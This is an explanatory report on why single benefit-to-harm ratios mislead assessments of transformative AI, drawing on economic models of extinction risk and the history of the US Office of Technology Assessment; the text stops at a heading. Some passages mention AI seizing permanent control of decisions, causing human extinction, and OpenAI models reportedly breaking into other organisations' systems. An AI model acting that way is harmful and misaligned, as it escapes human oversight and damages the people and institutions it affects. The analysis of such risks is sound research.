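# Why single benefit-to-harm ratios mislead assessments of transformative AI

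## What a benefit-to-harm ratio is and where AI decisions use one

A benefit-to-harm ratio is the total expected benefits of a technology, project or policy divided by its total expected harms. A dam with expected benefits of $300 million and expected harms of $100 million has a ratio of 3:1. Someone who says "the benefits outweigh the harms" is claiming that the ratio is above one, without giving a figure. Governments have long calculated such ratios for public works. Executives, officials and journalists now use similar summaries for artificial intelligence, including transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that could change society or the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

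Benefit-to-harm ratios are one possible product of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options, usually for a legislature or agency. The British government has a similar process called appraisal. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance for officials judging proposals, defines appraisal as assessing the "costs, benefits and risks of different options" for reaching the government's objectives. The options matter a good deal for AI because a ratio always compares something with an alternative, even when the person quoting it names none.

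### Altman's claim and its exception

On October 4, 2026, Politico published an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Asked how his views differed from those of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and wants stricter regulation, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He would not restrict access even if that guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". OpenAI's own models had recently caused such harm by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into Australian government systems.

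An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies a ratio of at least 100:1. The reported remarks don't include a list of effects, prices or probabilities, and it isn't clear what Altman was counting. "More good stuff than bad stuff" could compare the number of good and bad uses or their total value, and the two comparisons can easily give opposite results. Suppose people put a system to 1,000 good uses worth 1 unit each and one bad use that does 10,000 units of harm. Good uses outnumber bad ones 1,000 to 1, but the harm is ten times the benefit.

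Altman also made an exception. He would accept "bounded risks" and risks that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he counted "a serious loss of control to AI" as catastrophic, and that he had told Fortune magazine he would not accept a 10 percent chance that AI kills people this decade. He didn't say how much benefit would make that chance acceptable, and the natural reading is that no amount would. So he weighs ordinary harms against benefits but refuses to do so for the worst harms. The headline of International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says People Must Accept AI's 'Bad Things'* (2026) continues "As Benefits Outweigh Costs" and omits the exception, as fairly often happens when qualified judgements are reported.

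Altman's critics mostly did not dispute the size of the ratio. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making the decision for everyone else, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus said that the public was being asked to put up with harm so that Altman's side could get rich and powerful. A larger ratio would not resolve either objection, because they concern who decides and who gains.

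The interview bears on several actual decisions. Companies decide whether to train and release a model. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, requires a risk-benefit determination, and the company has published the result. Legislators decide what companies must disclose. A California law that OpenAI has backed requires them to publish a safety framework and report any loss of control over a model. Regulators might one day decide whether a model can be released. Amodei has proposed a body like the US aviation regulator that could block or reverse a release if the model fell short of a public safety standard. In Florida, the state has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party.

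A single ratio for "AI" doesn't settle any of these decisions, because nobody is choosing between all of AI and none of it. Suppose a company can release a model today, with expected benefits of 1,000 and expected harms of 100, or after six more months of testing, with expected benefits of 950 and expected harms of 20. The benefits outweigh the harms either way, but waiting is better by 30 because it avoids 80 of harm and gives up only 50 of benefit.

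### How an analyst builds a ratio

Take a made-up example, a hospital system that is thinking of buying AI software to read scans. The analyst works through five steps.

1. List the effects. The software should catch disease earlier and so prevent 8 deaths. It should free some of the radiologists' time. It should also cause 1 death by missing a tumour that a person would have caught, and it might leak patient records.
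2. Put a price on each. For deaths, American officials use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, so the 8 deaths prevented come to $80 million and the 1 death caused to $10 million. Say that the radiologists' time is worth $20 million and that a leak would cost $100 million.
3. Multiply each effect by its probability. The result is its expected value, and the expected value of a whole decision is the size of each outcome times its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent, the leak enters the books as $10 million.
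4. Discount effects that come later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells analysts to multiply each year's costs and benefits by a discount factor for that year, which turns them into "present value". If the leak would come ten years from now and the rate is 3 percent a year, the factor is 1/1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74, and the $10 million shrinks to $7.4 million.
5. Add up each column and divide. Benefits are $100 million, harms are $17.4 million, and the ratio is about 5.7:1.

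The value of a statistical life is the price people put on small reductions in their risk of death, though it is easy to misread as the price of a person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose. Economists call this approach willingness to pay.

Every step involves a choice, and some choices change the ratio a lot. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the ratio for the scan reader rises to 6.6:1, only because the leak would happen far in the future. The probability of the leak matters more. The ratio is 9.3:1 at a probability of 1 percent and 3.1:1 at 30 percent, and an analyst with little data on leaks of this kind might defend either. Anything left off the list, such as radiologists slowly losing the skill to check the software, counts as zero.

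### Ratio against net benefit

The same two totals also give the net benefit, which is total expected benefits minus total expected harms. For the scan reader, it is $82.6 million. Unlike the net benefit, the ratio depends on whether the analyst counts an item as a benefit or as a reduction in harm.

Suppose an AI coding assistant produces benefits of 1,000 and harms of 100, and half of the harm is the cost of fixing bugs it introduced. One analyst counts the repairs as a harm and gets 1,000 to 100, or 10:1. Another subtracts them from the productivity gain, which is just as reasonable, and gets 950 to 50, or 19:1. The analysts agree on every fact, and both find a net benefit of 900. The table takes this kind of reclassification further.

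| Harm rebooked as a smaller benefit | Benefits | Harms | Ratio | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10:1 | 900 |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | 19:1 | 900 |
| 90 | 910 | 10 | 91:1 | 900 |
| 99 | 901 | 1 | 901:1 | 900 |

So a ratio can rise almost a hundredfold with no change in anyone's life, and it can fall the same way. If the software lets employers cut 900 from their wage bills, workers may lose 900 in pay. An analyst who counts the saving as a benefit and the lost pay as a harm then has 1,900 against 1,000, or 1.9:1, though the net benefit is still 900.

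Subtracting the same amount from both benefits and harms changes the size of the ratio but can't push it from above one to below one. The net benefit stays the same, and the ratio is above one exactly when the net benefit is positive. This kind of accounting change therefore can't alter the conclusion that benefits outweigh harms, but it can alter the "orders of magnitude" part of Altman's claim.

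Altman counts exclusion as a harm: he told Politico that things could go "horribly wrong" if people were shut out of AI's power and benefits. He also rejected the idea that one lab should hold the technology and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes cover only the most advanced models. An analyst could count people's agency as a benefit of open access or as a harm of restriction, but counting it as both would count it twice. The analyst would also first have to put a value on it.

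American guidance has warned against ratios for some time. The economist Glenn Blomquist reviewed a draft revision of Circular A-4, the federal government's manual for analysing regulations. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist (2025) endorses the draft's statement that benefit-cost ratios "are not meaningful indicators of net benefits" and lists it among the points he stresses to his students.

Ranking projects by their ratio of benefit to cost works when a fixed budget limits what can be built, which explains much of the ratio's popularity. Suppose a transport ministry has $100 million. It can build two roads that cost $50 million each and yield $200 million each, or one bridge that costs $100 million and yields $300 million. The bridge has the largest net benefit of any single project, $200 million against $150 million for each road. But each road returns 4:1 and the bridge 3:1, and the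 two roads together yield $400 million for the same money. Harms from AI, such as a hacked hospital, don't draw on a fixed budget, so getting the most benefit per unit of harm isn't obviously the right goal. A project with benefits of 20 and harms of 1 has a higher ratio than one with benefits of 1,000 and harms of 100, but its net benefit is 19 rather than 900.

Ratios fit public spending best, but even there the British Treasury has been backing away from them. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a "continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios" among the problems to fix. The new guidance of February 2026 tells officials not to judge value for money by ratio thresholds, and allows that a proposal with a ratio below one may still be worth the money, as Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* points out. The government kept the ratio as evidence but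 ruled out using it as a "crude pass/fail test", in the words of HM Treasury's *New Green Book*. The same Treasury review found the old guidance poor at assessing "transformational change", and promised better advice on it and an independent review of the discount rate. Transformative AI is a clear case of such change, and is unlikely to be easier to assess by this method than a railway.

### Whole risk or added risk

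AI assessments in particular also depend on whether they measure absolute risk, which is the whole risk that a system poses, or marginal risk, which is the part it adds to the risk already posed by other systems. Suppose that a new model, considered alone, brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 1,000 units. But if attackers could do nearly as well with models already on the market, the release might raise the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, and the marginal expected harm would be 100 units. If the benefits are 1,000 units, the benefit-to-harm ratio is 1:1 using absolute risk and 10:1 using marginal risk.

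Sunil reports that Altman warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open-source models, which anyone can download. If those problems are coming anyway, OpenAI's own share of the harm looks smaller under the marginal method. But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If users could get nine tenths of the benefit from those rival models, the new model adds only 100 of benefit, and the ratio is back to 1:1. An assessment that compares absolute benefits with marginal harms mixes two baselines and makes the product look better than it should. Marginal figures can also mislead when several developers use them. Ten developers who each add 0.1 points of risk together add about one percentage point, yet each can truthfully call its own contribution small.

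### Three projects with the same ratio

Even if the list of benefits and harms is complete, the prices and probabilities are right, and everyone uses the same accounting rules, three projects can have identical ratios and still differ in ways that most people care about. Suppose each project has an expected benefit of 1,000, shared equally among 1,000 people, and an expected harm of 100.

| Project | The harm | Expected harm | Ratio | Net benefit |
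| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairable | A certain loss of 100, spread evenly, which people can make good | 100 | 10:1 | 900 |
| Ruinous | A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, with no recovery | 100 | 10:1 | 900 |
| Lopsided | A certain loss of 100 that falls wholly on 1 percent of people | 100 | 10:1 | 900 |

Under the Repairable project, each person gains 1, loses 0.1 and ends up 0.9 better off. Under the Lopsided project, 990 people end up 1 better off, while the other 10 gain 1, lose 10 and end up 9 worse off. Under the Ruinous project, everyone will very probably gain 1 and lose nothing, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone permanently loses 100. Its expected harm is 0.1 per person, but each person would actually lose either nothing or 100.

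Switching from the ratio to the net benefit doesn't help here, because the net benefit is 900 for every project. Unlike the bookkeeping problem, this one has no technical fix, because the disagreement is over whether and how the differences between the projects should count.

Some economists and philosophers would keep one overall figure. On the strict version of this view, the three projects are equally good, and anyone who prefers the Repairable one needs to justify it. On a looser version, the differences matter, and the analyst should include them in the figure, for instance by giving a loss more weight when it falls on someone poorer. An itemised assessment lists benefits and harms separately, with who bears them and how sure the estimates are, and leaves the weighing to whoever is accountable for the decision. That person would see the 10 losers and the 1 in 1,000 chance but would have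 no formula for deciding how much they matter. The remaining approach sets a risk limit, a level of risk that a project may not exceed whatever its benefits. If the limit on unrecoverable losses were 1 in 10,000, the Ruinous project would fail even with benefits of a million. Altman's exception for loss of control is a limit of this kind, though he has yet to put a number on it.

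## The case for one overall figure

People who defend a single overall figure point out that officials put prices on harm whether or not they mean to. If a transport ministry turns down a $30 million safety measure that would prevent two deaths, it has in effect decided that preventing a death is worth less than $15 million. If the environment ministry meanwhile spends $60 million on a rule that prevents one death, moving that money to the transport measure and another like it would prevent four deaths instead of one. Officials can see this only if they compare both decisions on the same scale.

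Defenders of a common scale also argue that it makes lobbying harder. For a moving story about jobs lost or patients saved to count in the total, its tellers have to say how many jobs or patients, how likely the effect is and compared with what, and opponents can challenge each number. The scale also gives some weight to disasters that have never happened, which politicians find easy to ignore because there are no victims to campaign about them.

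Defenders of a single figure also have an answer to the Repairable, Ruinous and Lopsided projects, which share a ratio of 10:1. They would ask anyone who prefers the Repairable project to the Ruinous one how much benefit they would give up to get it. If the answer is 200 out of 1,000, the analyst can subtract 200 from the Ruinous project's benefit and still use a single figure. Someone who won't give a number still has a preference, but nobody else can check whether they apply it consistently.

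### From flood control to nuclear power

The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the US federal government to take part in flood control projects if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs". The Army Corps of Engineers, which built many of the projects, therefore had to estimate both. "To whomsoever" meant that a dollar gained by a landowner far downstream counted the same as a dollar gained by anyone else. The test did not require the winners to compensate the losers.

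The test gave the Corps a reason to refuse a congressman's favourite dam, but it didn't end the bargaining. Supporters of a project could argue for a longer list of benefits or a lower interest rate, and critics spent decades accusing the Corps of choosing both to suit projects it already wanted. So the claim about lobbying is half right, since requiring a calculation moves the lobbying to the inputs, where outsiders can at least see it.

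In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had run a company that built nuclear reactors, extended this kind of reasoning to the risk of death. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, an article in Science, he tried to work out how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. He used accident records and spending rather than asking people, because he assumed that society had already reached a roughly acceptable balance for older technologies by trial and error.

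For each activity, Starr measured the risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars. For voluntary activities, such as skiing or flying a private plane, he used what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply, he used the activity's contribution to the average person's income. Then he plotted risk against benefit. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times as dangerous. He suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease, around one in a million per person per hour.

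Starr's factor of 1,000 is a useful reply to the complaint that one scale must treat all deaths alike. An analyst who accepts it can give imposed risks a far heavier weight and still end up with one figure. The factor is only as good as the assumption behind it, however, and in 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues tested that assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking and bicycles, for risk and for benefit. Starr's view that society had already struck a balance implied that riskier items would be more beneficial and that people would be content with existing levels of risk. Instead, the study found little relation between existing risk and benefit, and participants thought most current risks were too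 high. When asked what level of risk they would accept, they did tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. Features such as voluntariness, dread and unfamiliarity also affected their answers. This sample doesn't represent a country, but the result is enough to show that putting up with a risk differs from approving of it, because people may lack information, alternatives or any say.

Governments still use both approaches to estimate the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mainly follow Starr and infer the value from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. Either way, the value is based on small and fairly ordinary risks. Judging by the evidence from both Starr and Fischhoff, people would probably pay more to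 avoid an equal chance of dying in a disaster that they fear and didn't choose.

Critics of the AI industry also want to keep Starr's kind of analysis as a standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that frameworks devised by Starr and other US nuclear researchers in the Cold War still set the precedent for judging safety-critical systems, and that talk of an AI race with China now serves as an excuse to drop them.

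### What a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to AI, using $10 million as the value of an American life. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5 percent. The calculation gives no value to future generations.

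Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits that the comparison has limits and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk for certain. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones has to guess. His model assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that half of the 1 percent risk would remain however much anyone spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the other half, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. He then ran the model 10 million times with different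 values for each guess, including an extinction risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. The best budget was zero in the 33.1 percent of runs that combined a low risk with spending that hardly reduced it.

These budgets are too large for the risk that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 a person. On his assumptions, it would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, so people would pay about four times what they got. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the draft, which Jones marked as preliminary. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost to people.

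With ten years on both sides, the best budget is 15.8 percent for an extinction risk of 10 percent and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the best budget is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Whether these results refute Jones's conclusion that society should spend enormous sums depends on whose probability one uses. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the conclusion still stands for someone who shares that estimate.

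The other weak point is how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove. The model also assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, so that spending 1 percent of a year's GDP, or hundreds of billions of dollars, removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk. But if a few billion dollars of well-chosen research could cut a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent, the reduction would be worth $10,000 to each of 330 million Americans, or $3.3 trillion in total. In January 2026, Jones still recommended spending at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, though he told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

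Jones's mistake is a point in favour of the method. Because he wrote down every quantity, readers can find the mismatch, correct it and see which part of the conclusion still holds, which they can't do with Altman's "orders of magnitude".

### Catastrophe in an ordinary budget

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a more conventional route. Longtermist philosophers argue for preventing catastrophe mainly because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use this argument, because many voters reject its premise and it would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids these problems because it is based on what citizens would pay to protect themselves.

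They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the chance of one over the next decade at about 1.85 percent. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Next they estimate that a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit as follows.

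1. At least 5 in 9 people would die in a global catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 deaths prevented on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

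The ratio is about 1.6:1. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, covers the cost even without counting benefits to people born later. The calculation excludes benefits to other countries.

Most of the inputs are conservative. Shulman and Thornley believe that the package would actually cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the ratio rises above 20:1. A range from 1.6 to over 20 for one package is wide enough to make any single ratio look arbitrary, but the benefits exceed the costs throughout it.

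The case for spending rests on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit the evidence about ours, and they judge it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a hunch, and they present it honestly. With their other cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so a sceptic who thinks it would achieve half of what they claim can reject it. The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. They don't calculate a separate benefit-to-cost ratio for the AI spending, which may well be much better than the average.

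### Whether to build it at all

The calculations so far avoid a common criticism of cost-benefit analysis, that it approves dangerous projects. They do so without giving any weight to unborn people or adding a special penalty for extinction. But they all estimate how much to spend on safety. When economists use similar calculations to assess whether to build transformative AI at all, they can get opposite answers.

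Jones took up that question in an earlier model (2024), in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, usually get the opposite result. They define transformative AI more narrowly than this report does, as AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. They expect such a system to permanently take over important decisions, and they compare the possible outcomes.

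In the good scenario, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human flourishing and a fully automated economy grows at the pace of computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In the bad scenarios, humans die out, either immediately or later. Later extinction could come from a random event that turns a slowly growing risk into a disaster, or from the AI's actions once it has learned something new or gained a new ability. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on humanity's behalf. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and would often refuse to build the AI if the risk could not fall to zero. Their scenarios leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they regard the total risk as higher.

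The disagreement depends mainly on whether wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer. If it can, a rich enough future can make up for almost any risk, but not if wellbeing levels off. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner refuses the risk unless wellbeing can rise without limit, as Jones's earlier model allows.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, which makes each year of life worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption. The table applies that value to living people only and shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that would leave them better off on average. In the "no limit" column, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In the "levels off" column, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, as in Jones's 2025 model.

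| What everyone gets if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk, no limit | Highest acceptable risk, levels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the consumption | 34% | 17% |
| 100 times the consumption | 51% | 18% |
| 10,000 times the consumption | 67% | 18% |
| 100 times the consumption and twice as many years to live | 75% | 59% |

The calculation favors AI because it assumes that the gains arrive at once and that nobody would get richer without it. Even so, if wellbeing levels off as consumption rises, going from 10 times to 10,000 times today's consumption barely changes the acceptable risk. Extra years of life change it a lot, and the boldest calculation of this type depends mainly on them.

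Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make extinction by AI a serious academic topic. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human ability, is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He puts average remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, remaining life would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of annihilation below 97 percent.

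With a gain of only 20 years, the same formula gives a limit of 33 percent. Bostrom also allows for waiting while safety improves. During a delay, people die of ordinary illness, but a safer launch saves lives. In most of his cases, the best wait is a few years at most. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting adds little safety, and so does very fast progress because a short wait is enough. He thinks the most useful pause would come once the system exists and researchers can study it directly. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

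The 97 percent comes from counting only people who are alive now. Suppose instead that all life-years count equally, whoever lives them, and that the population would stay the same size for the next 10,000 years with or without superintelligence. Longer lives would mean fewer births and the same total number of life-years. The acceptable risk of annihilation would fall from 97 percent to zero, unless superintelligence also made life better or protected humanity from other disasters. Both calculations are arithmetically sound, but they rest on different answers to the moral question of whose life-years count, and a reader who saw only the 97 percent would not know that the question had come up.

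Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself imply any policy, and in a preface to the online version he stresses that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into military programmes or less careful countries. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

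The models differ less on safety spending than on whether to build transformative AI. Even in the version of Growiec and Prettner's model where a rich future can outweigh extinction, the planner would pay a very large amount to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient would also want a better surgeon. Someone could accept Bostrom's case for launching early and still want a safety budget many times today's, if the money would reduce the risk.

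### Working backwards from the cost

Since the size and likelihood of AI disasters are so uncertain, an analyst can also start from the cost of a safety measure and ask how much good it would have to do. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger took a similar approach in an October 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation. The report explores "what must be true" for the benefits of measures against AI risk to justify their costs, according to the summary on RAND's page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the damaging incidents considered in the report as costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

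Suppose a measure costs $2 billion a year. To pay for itself against an incident that would do $100 billion of damage, it must cut the yearly probability of that incident by 2 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but engineers and insurers would have some evidence for debating whether the measure could achieve it. Against the death of every American, valued at $10 million each, the same measure needs to cut the probability by only about 1 in 1.65 million. Almost any sensible measure might do that, but no test could detect so small a reduction, so we couldn't distinguish a measure that works from a useless one. Working backwards is therefore most useful for incidents of middling size and is of little use for extinction. The same difficulty arises with fat-tailed harms, which are discussed later in the report.

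Jackson (2026) argues for summing benefits and costs in terms of national competition. He holds that countries should aim for the largest net benefit from AI, not the largest benefit, because frequent accidents could cancel much of the gain. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its accidents better could overtake the first adopter. He explicitly leaves out how benefits and costs are divided between rich and poor or between generations.

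In another RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares AI that assists workers with AI that acts autonomously. He estimates that giving up the autonomous kind until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at about 1.2 times a year's output per head, so the two estimates can be put on one scale. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worth it if doing so spared everyone an added risk of death of between about 1 and 2.4 percent.

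Defenders of a common scale have that comparison in mind. It turns a dispute about growth and safety into a question about one probability. But the guesses that Growiec and Prettner collect for the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from 0, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent, which by this arithmetic would be several times the risk needed to justify giving up autonomous AI. However, Sytsma's figure covers only economic growth. Anyone who expects AI to add centuries to human life, as Bostrom does, would put the break-even risk far higher.

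## The case for itemised assessment: the Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress had to judge supersonic airliners, pesticides and nuclear power partly from cost-benefit calculations by federal agencies. These agencies often wanted to build the projects, and Congress had few experts of its own to check their calculations. In 1967 Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill to create a technology assessment board. The bill failed, so his subcommittee commissioned studies of the idea, including one from the National Academy of Sciences.

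### What the founders thought a total left out

The National Academy of Sciences panel that produced *Technology* (1969) included Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg. Its chairman, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, admits in a letter at the front of the report that many members began as sceptics. The panel had planned to study past failures to foresee a technology's effects, but dropped the plan because technologies varied too much for a few cases to represent them.

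*Approaches and Recommendations*, the part of the National Academies' report that proposes new institutions, criticises existing assessments for ignoring wider social and environmental effects and for giving too little weight to keeping future choices open, which economists call option value. It also objects that analysts tended to share the enthusiasms of a narrow group, usually the technology's promoters, and that the public had little chance to take part.

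Better data would fix some of this, but in an endnote the panel also raised a theoretical objection to adding up everyone's interests. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Allow | Test | Ban |
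| B | Test | Ban | Allow |
| C | Ban | Allow | Test |

Two of the three prefer allowing to testing, two prefer testing to banning, and two prefer banning to allowing, so every option loses to another in a majority vote. The National Academies panel concluded that "the greatest good for the greatest number" was, at least in this sense, logically impossible.

Arrow's proof applies to rankings, so it still allows cost-benefit analysts to add up amounts of money. To do so, they have to assume that a dollar matters equally to everyone or choose a weight for each person. The proof shows why nobody can produce a total without an ethical assumption of this kind.

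The panel concluded that elected politicians and the regulators who answer to them should choose between technologies, because doing so means choosing between conflicting interests. A new assessment body should be able to "study and to recommend but not to act". It should not promote or regulate any technology, or have the power to clear new projects, because any of these would give it a stake in the findings of its assessments. The panel hoped to raise the level of political debate and explicitly did not want to replace it with expert judgement.

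The panel also acknowledged that its proposal could go wrong. Assessors might exaggerate risks, because a technology's problems are easier to foresee than the inventions that will solve them. Interest groups might use an assessment as a "misleading mantle of objectivity" for conclusions they had already reached. Publishing a list of effects could also help the wrong people. The panel imagined a city choosing between educational television broadcast from one centre and tapes that each teacher could play at will. An honest assessment would show that tapes gave teachers more freedom. School administrators who preferred central control would then know to oppose tapes, and they would probably be better organised than the teachers. The panel therefore wanted spokesmen for weak and scattered interests as well as better assessment.

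### An office that could not give orders

In October 1972 the U.S. Congress, in *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, created the Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA. Its basic job was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Act set eight tasks:

1. Identify the existing or probable effects of a technology.
2. Establish cause and effect where possible.
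3. Find other technical methods of carrying out a programme.
4. Find other programmes that would reach the same goal.
5. Estimate and compare the effects of these alternatives.
6. Present the findings to Congress.
7. Point out where more research or data are necessary.
8. Do related work that the office's board or the committees ask for.

None of the listed tasks requires a total or an overall judgement. Congress said it would use the information as "one factor" in its decisions. Half of the tasks concern alternatives or gaps in the evidence, which a benefit-to-harm ratio for a single project usually omits.

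Congress also tried to make the office hard for either party to capture. Its board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The director sat on the board without a vote. The board could make a recommendation only if a majority agreed, so every recommendation needed support from both parties. It could also issue subpoenas. A separate 12-member council, with ten members from outside government, advised the board on request.

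The 1969 panel had wanted a matching unit close to the president, but Congress created only its own. OTA therefore had a clear client but no influence over the agencies that ran the programmes.

### From a letter to a report

A full study began with a letter from a committee's leaders. According to *Office of Technology Assessment Health Program*, a history of the office's medical work, much of it grew out of a 1975 letter from Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Jacob Javits, a Republican. They asked whether costly new medical technologies should need justification before doctors put them into general use.

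OTA's staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired outside researchers, wrote drafts and sent them to reviewers. The staff made the final decisions about the report's content. The report usually described several policies that Congress could adopt and gave the arguments for and against each, without recommending one.

Itemised assessment still required someone to choose the subjects. In 1978 the Office of Technology Assessment asked more than 5,000 people which technological issues mattered most. They suggested 1,530 topics, and the staff found another 2,875 in published work. The staff and the advisory council combined and ranked these until 30 were left, which was already a kind of weighing, done before any committee saw a list of benefits and harms. The 1969 panel had recognised that assessors can't examine everything equally closely, and that a technology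 that gets more scrutiny may have to bear more of the cost of its side effects than one that escapes attention.

### OTA's own verdict on the ratio

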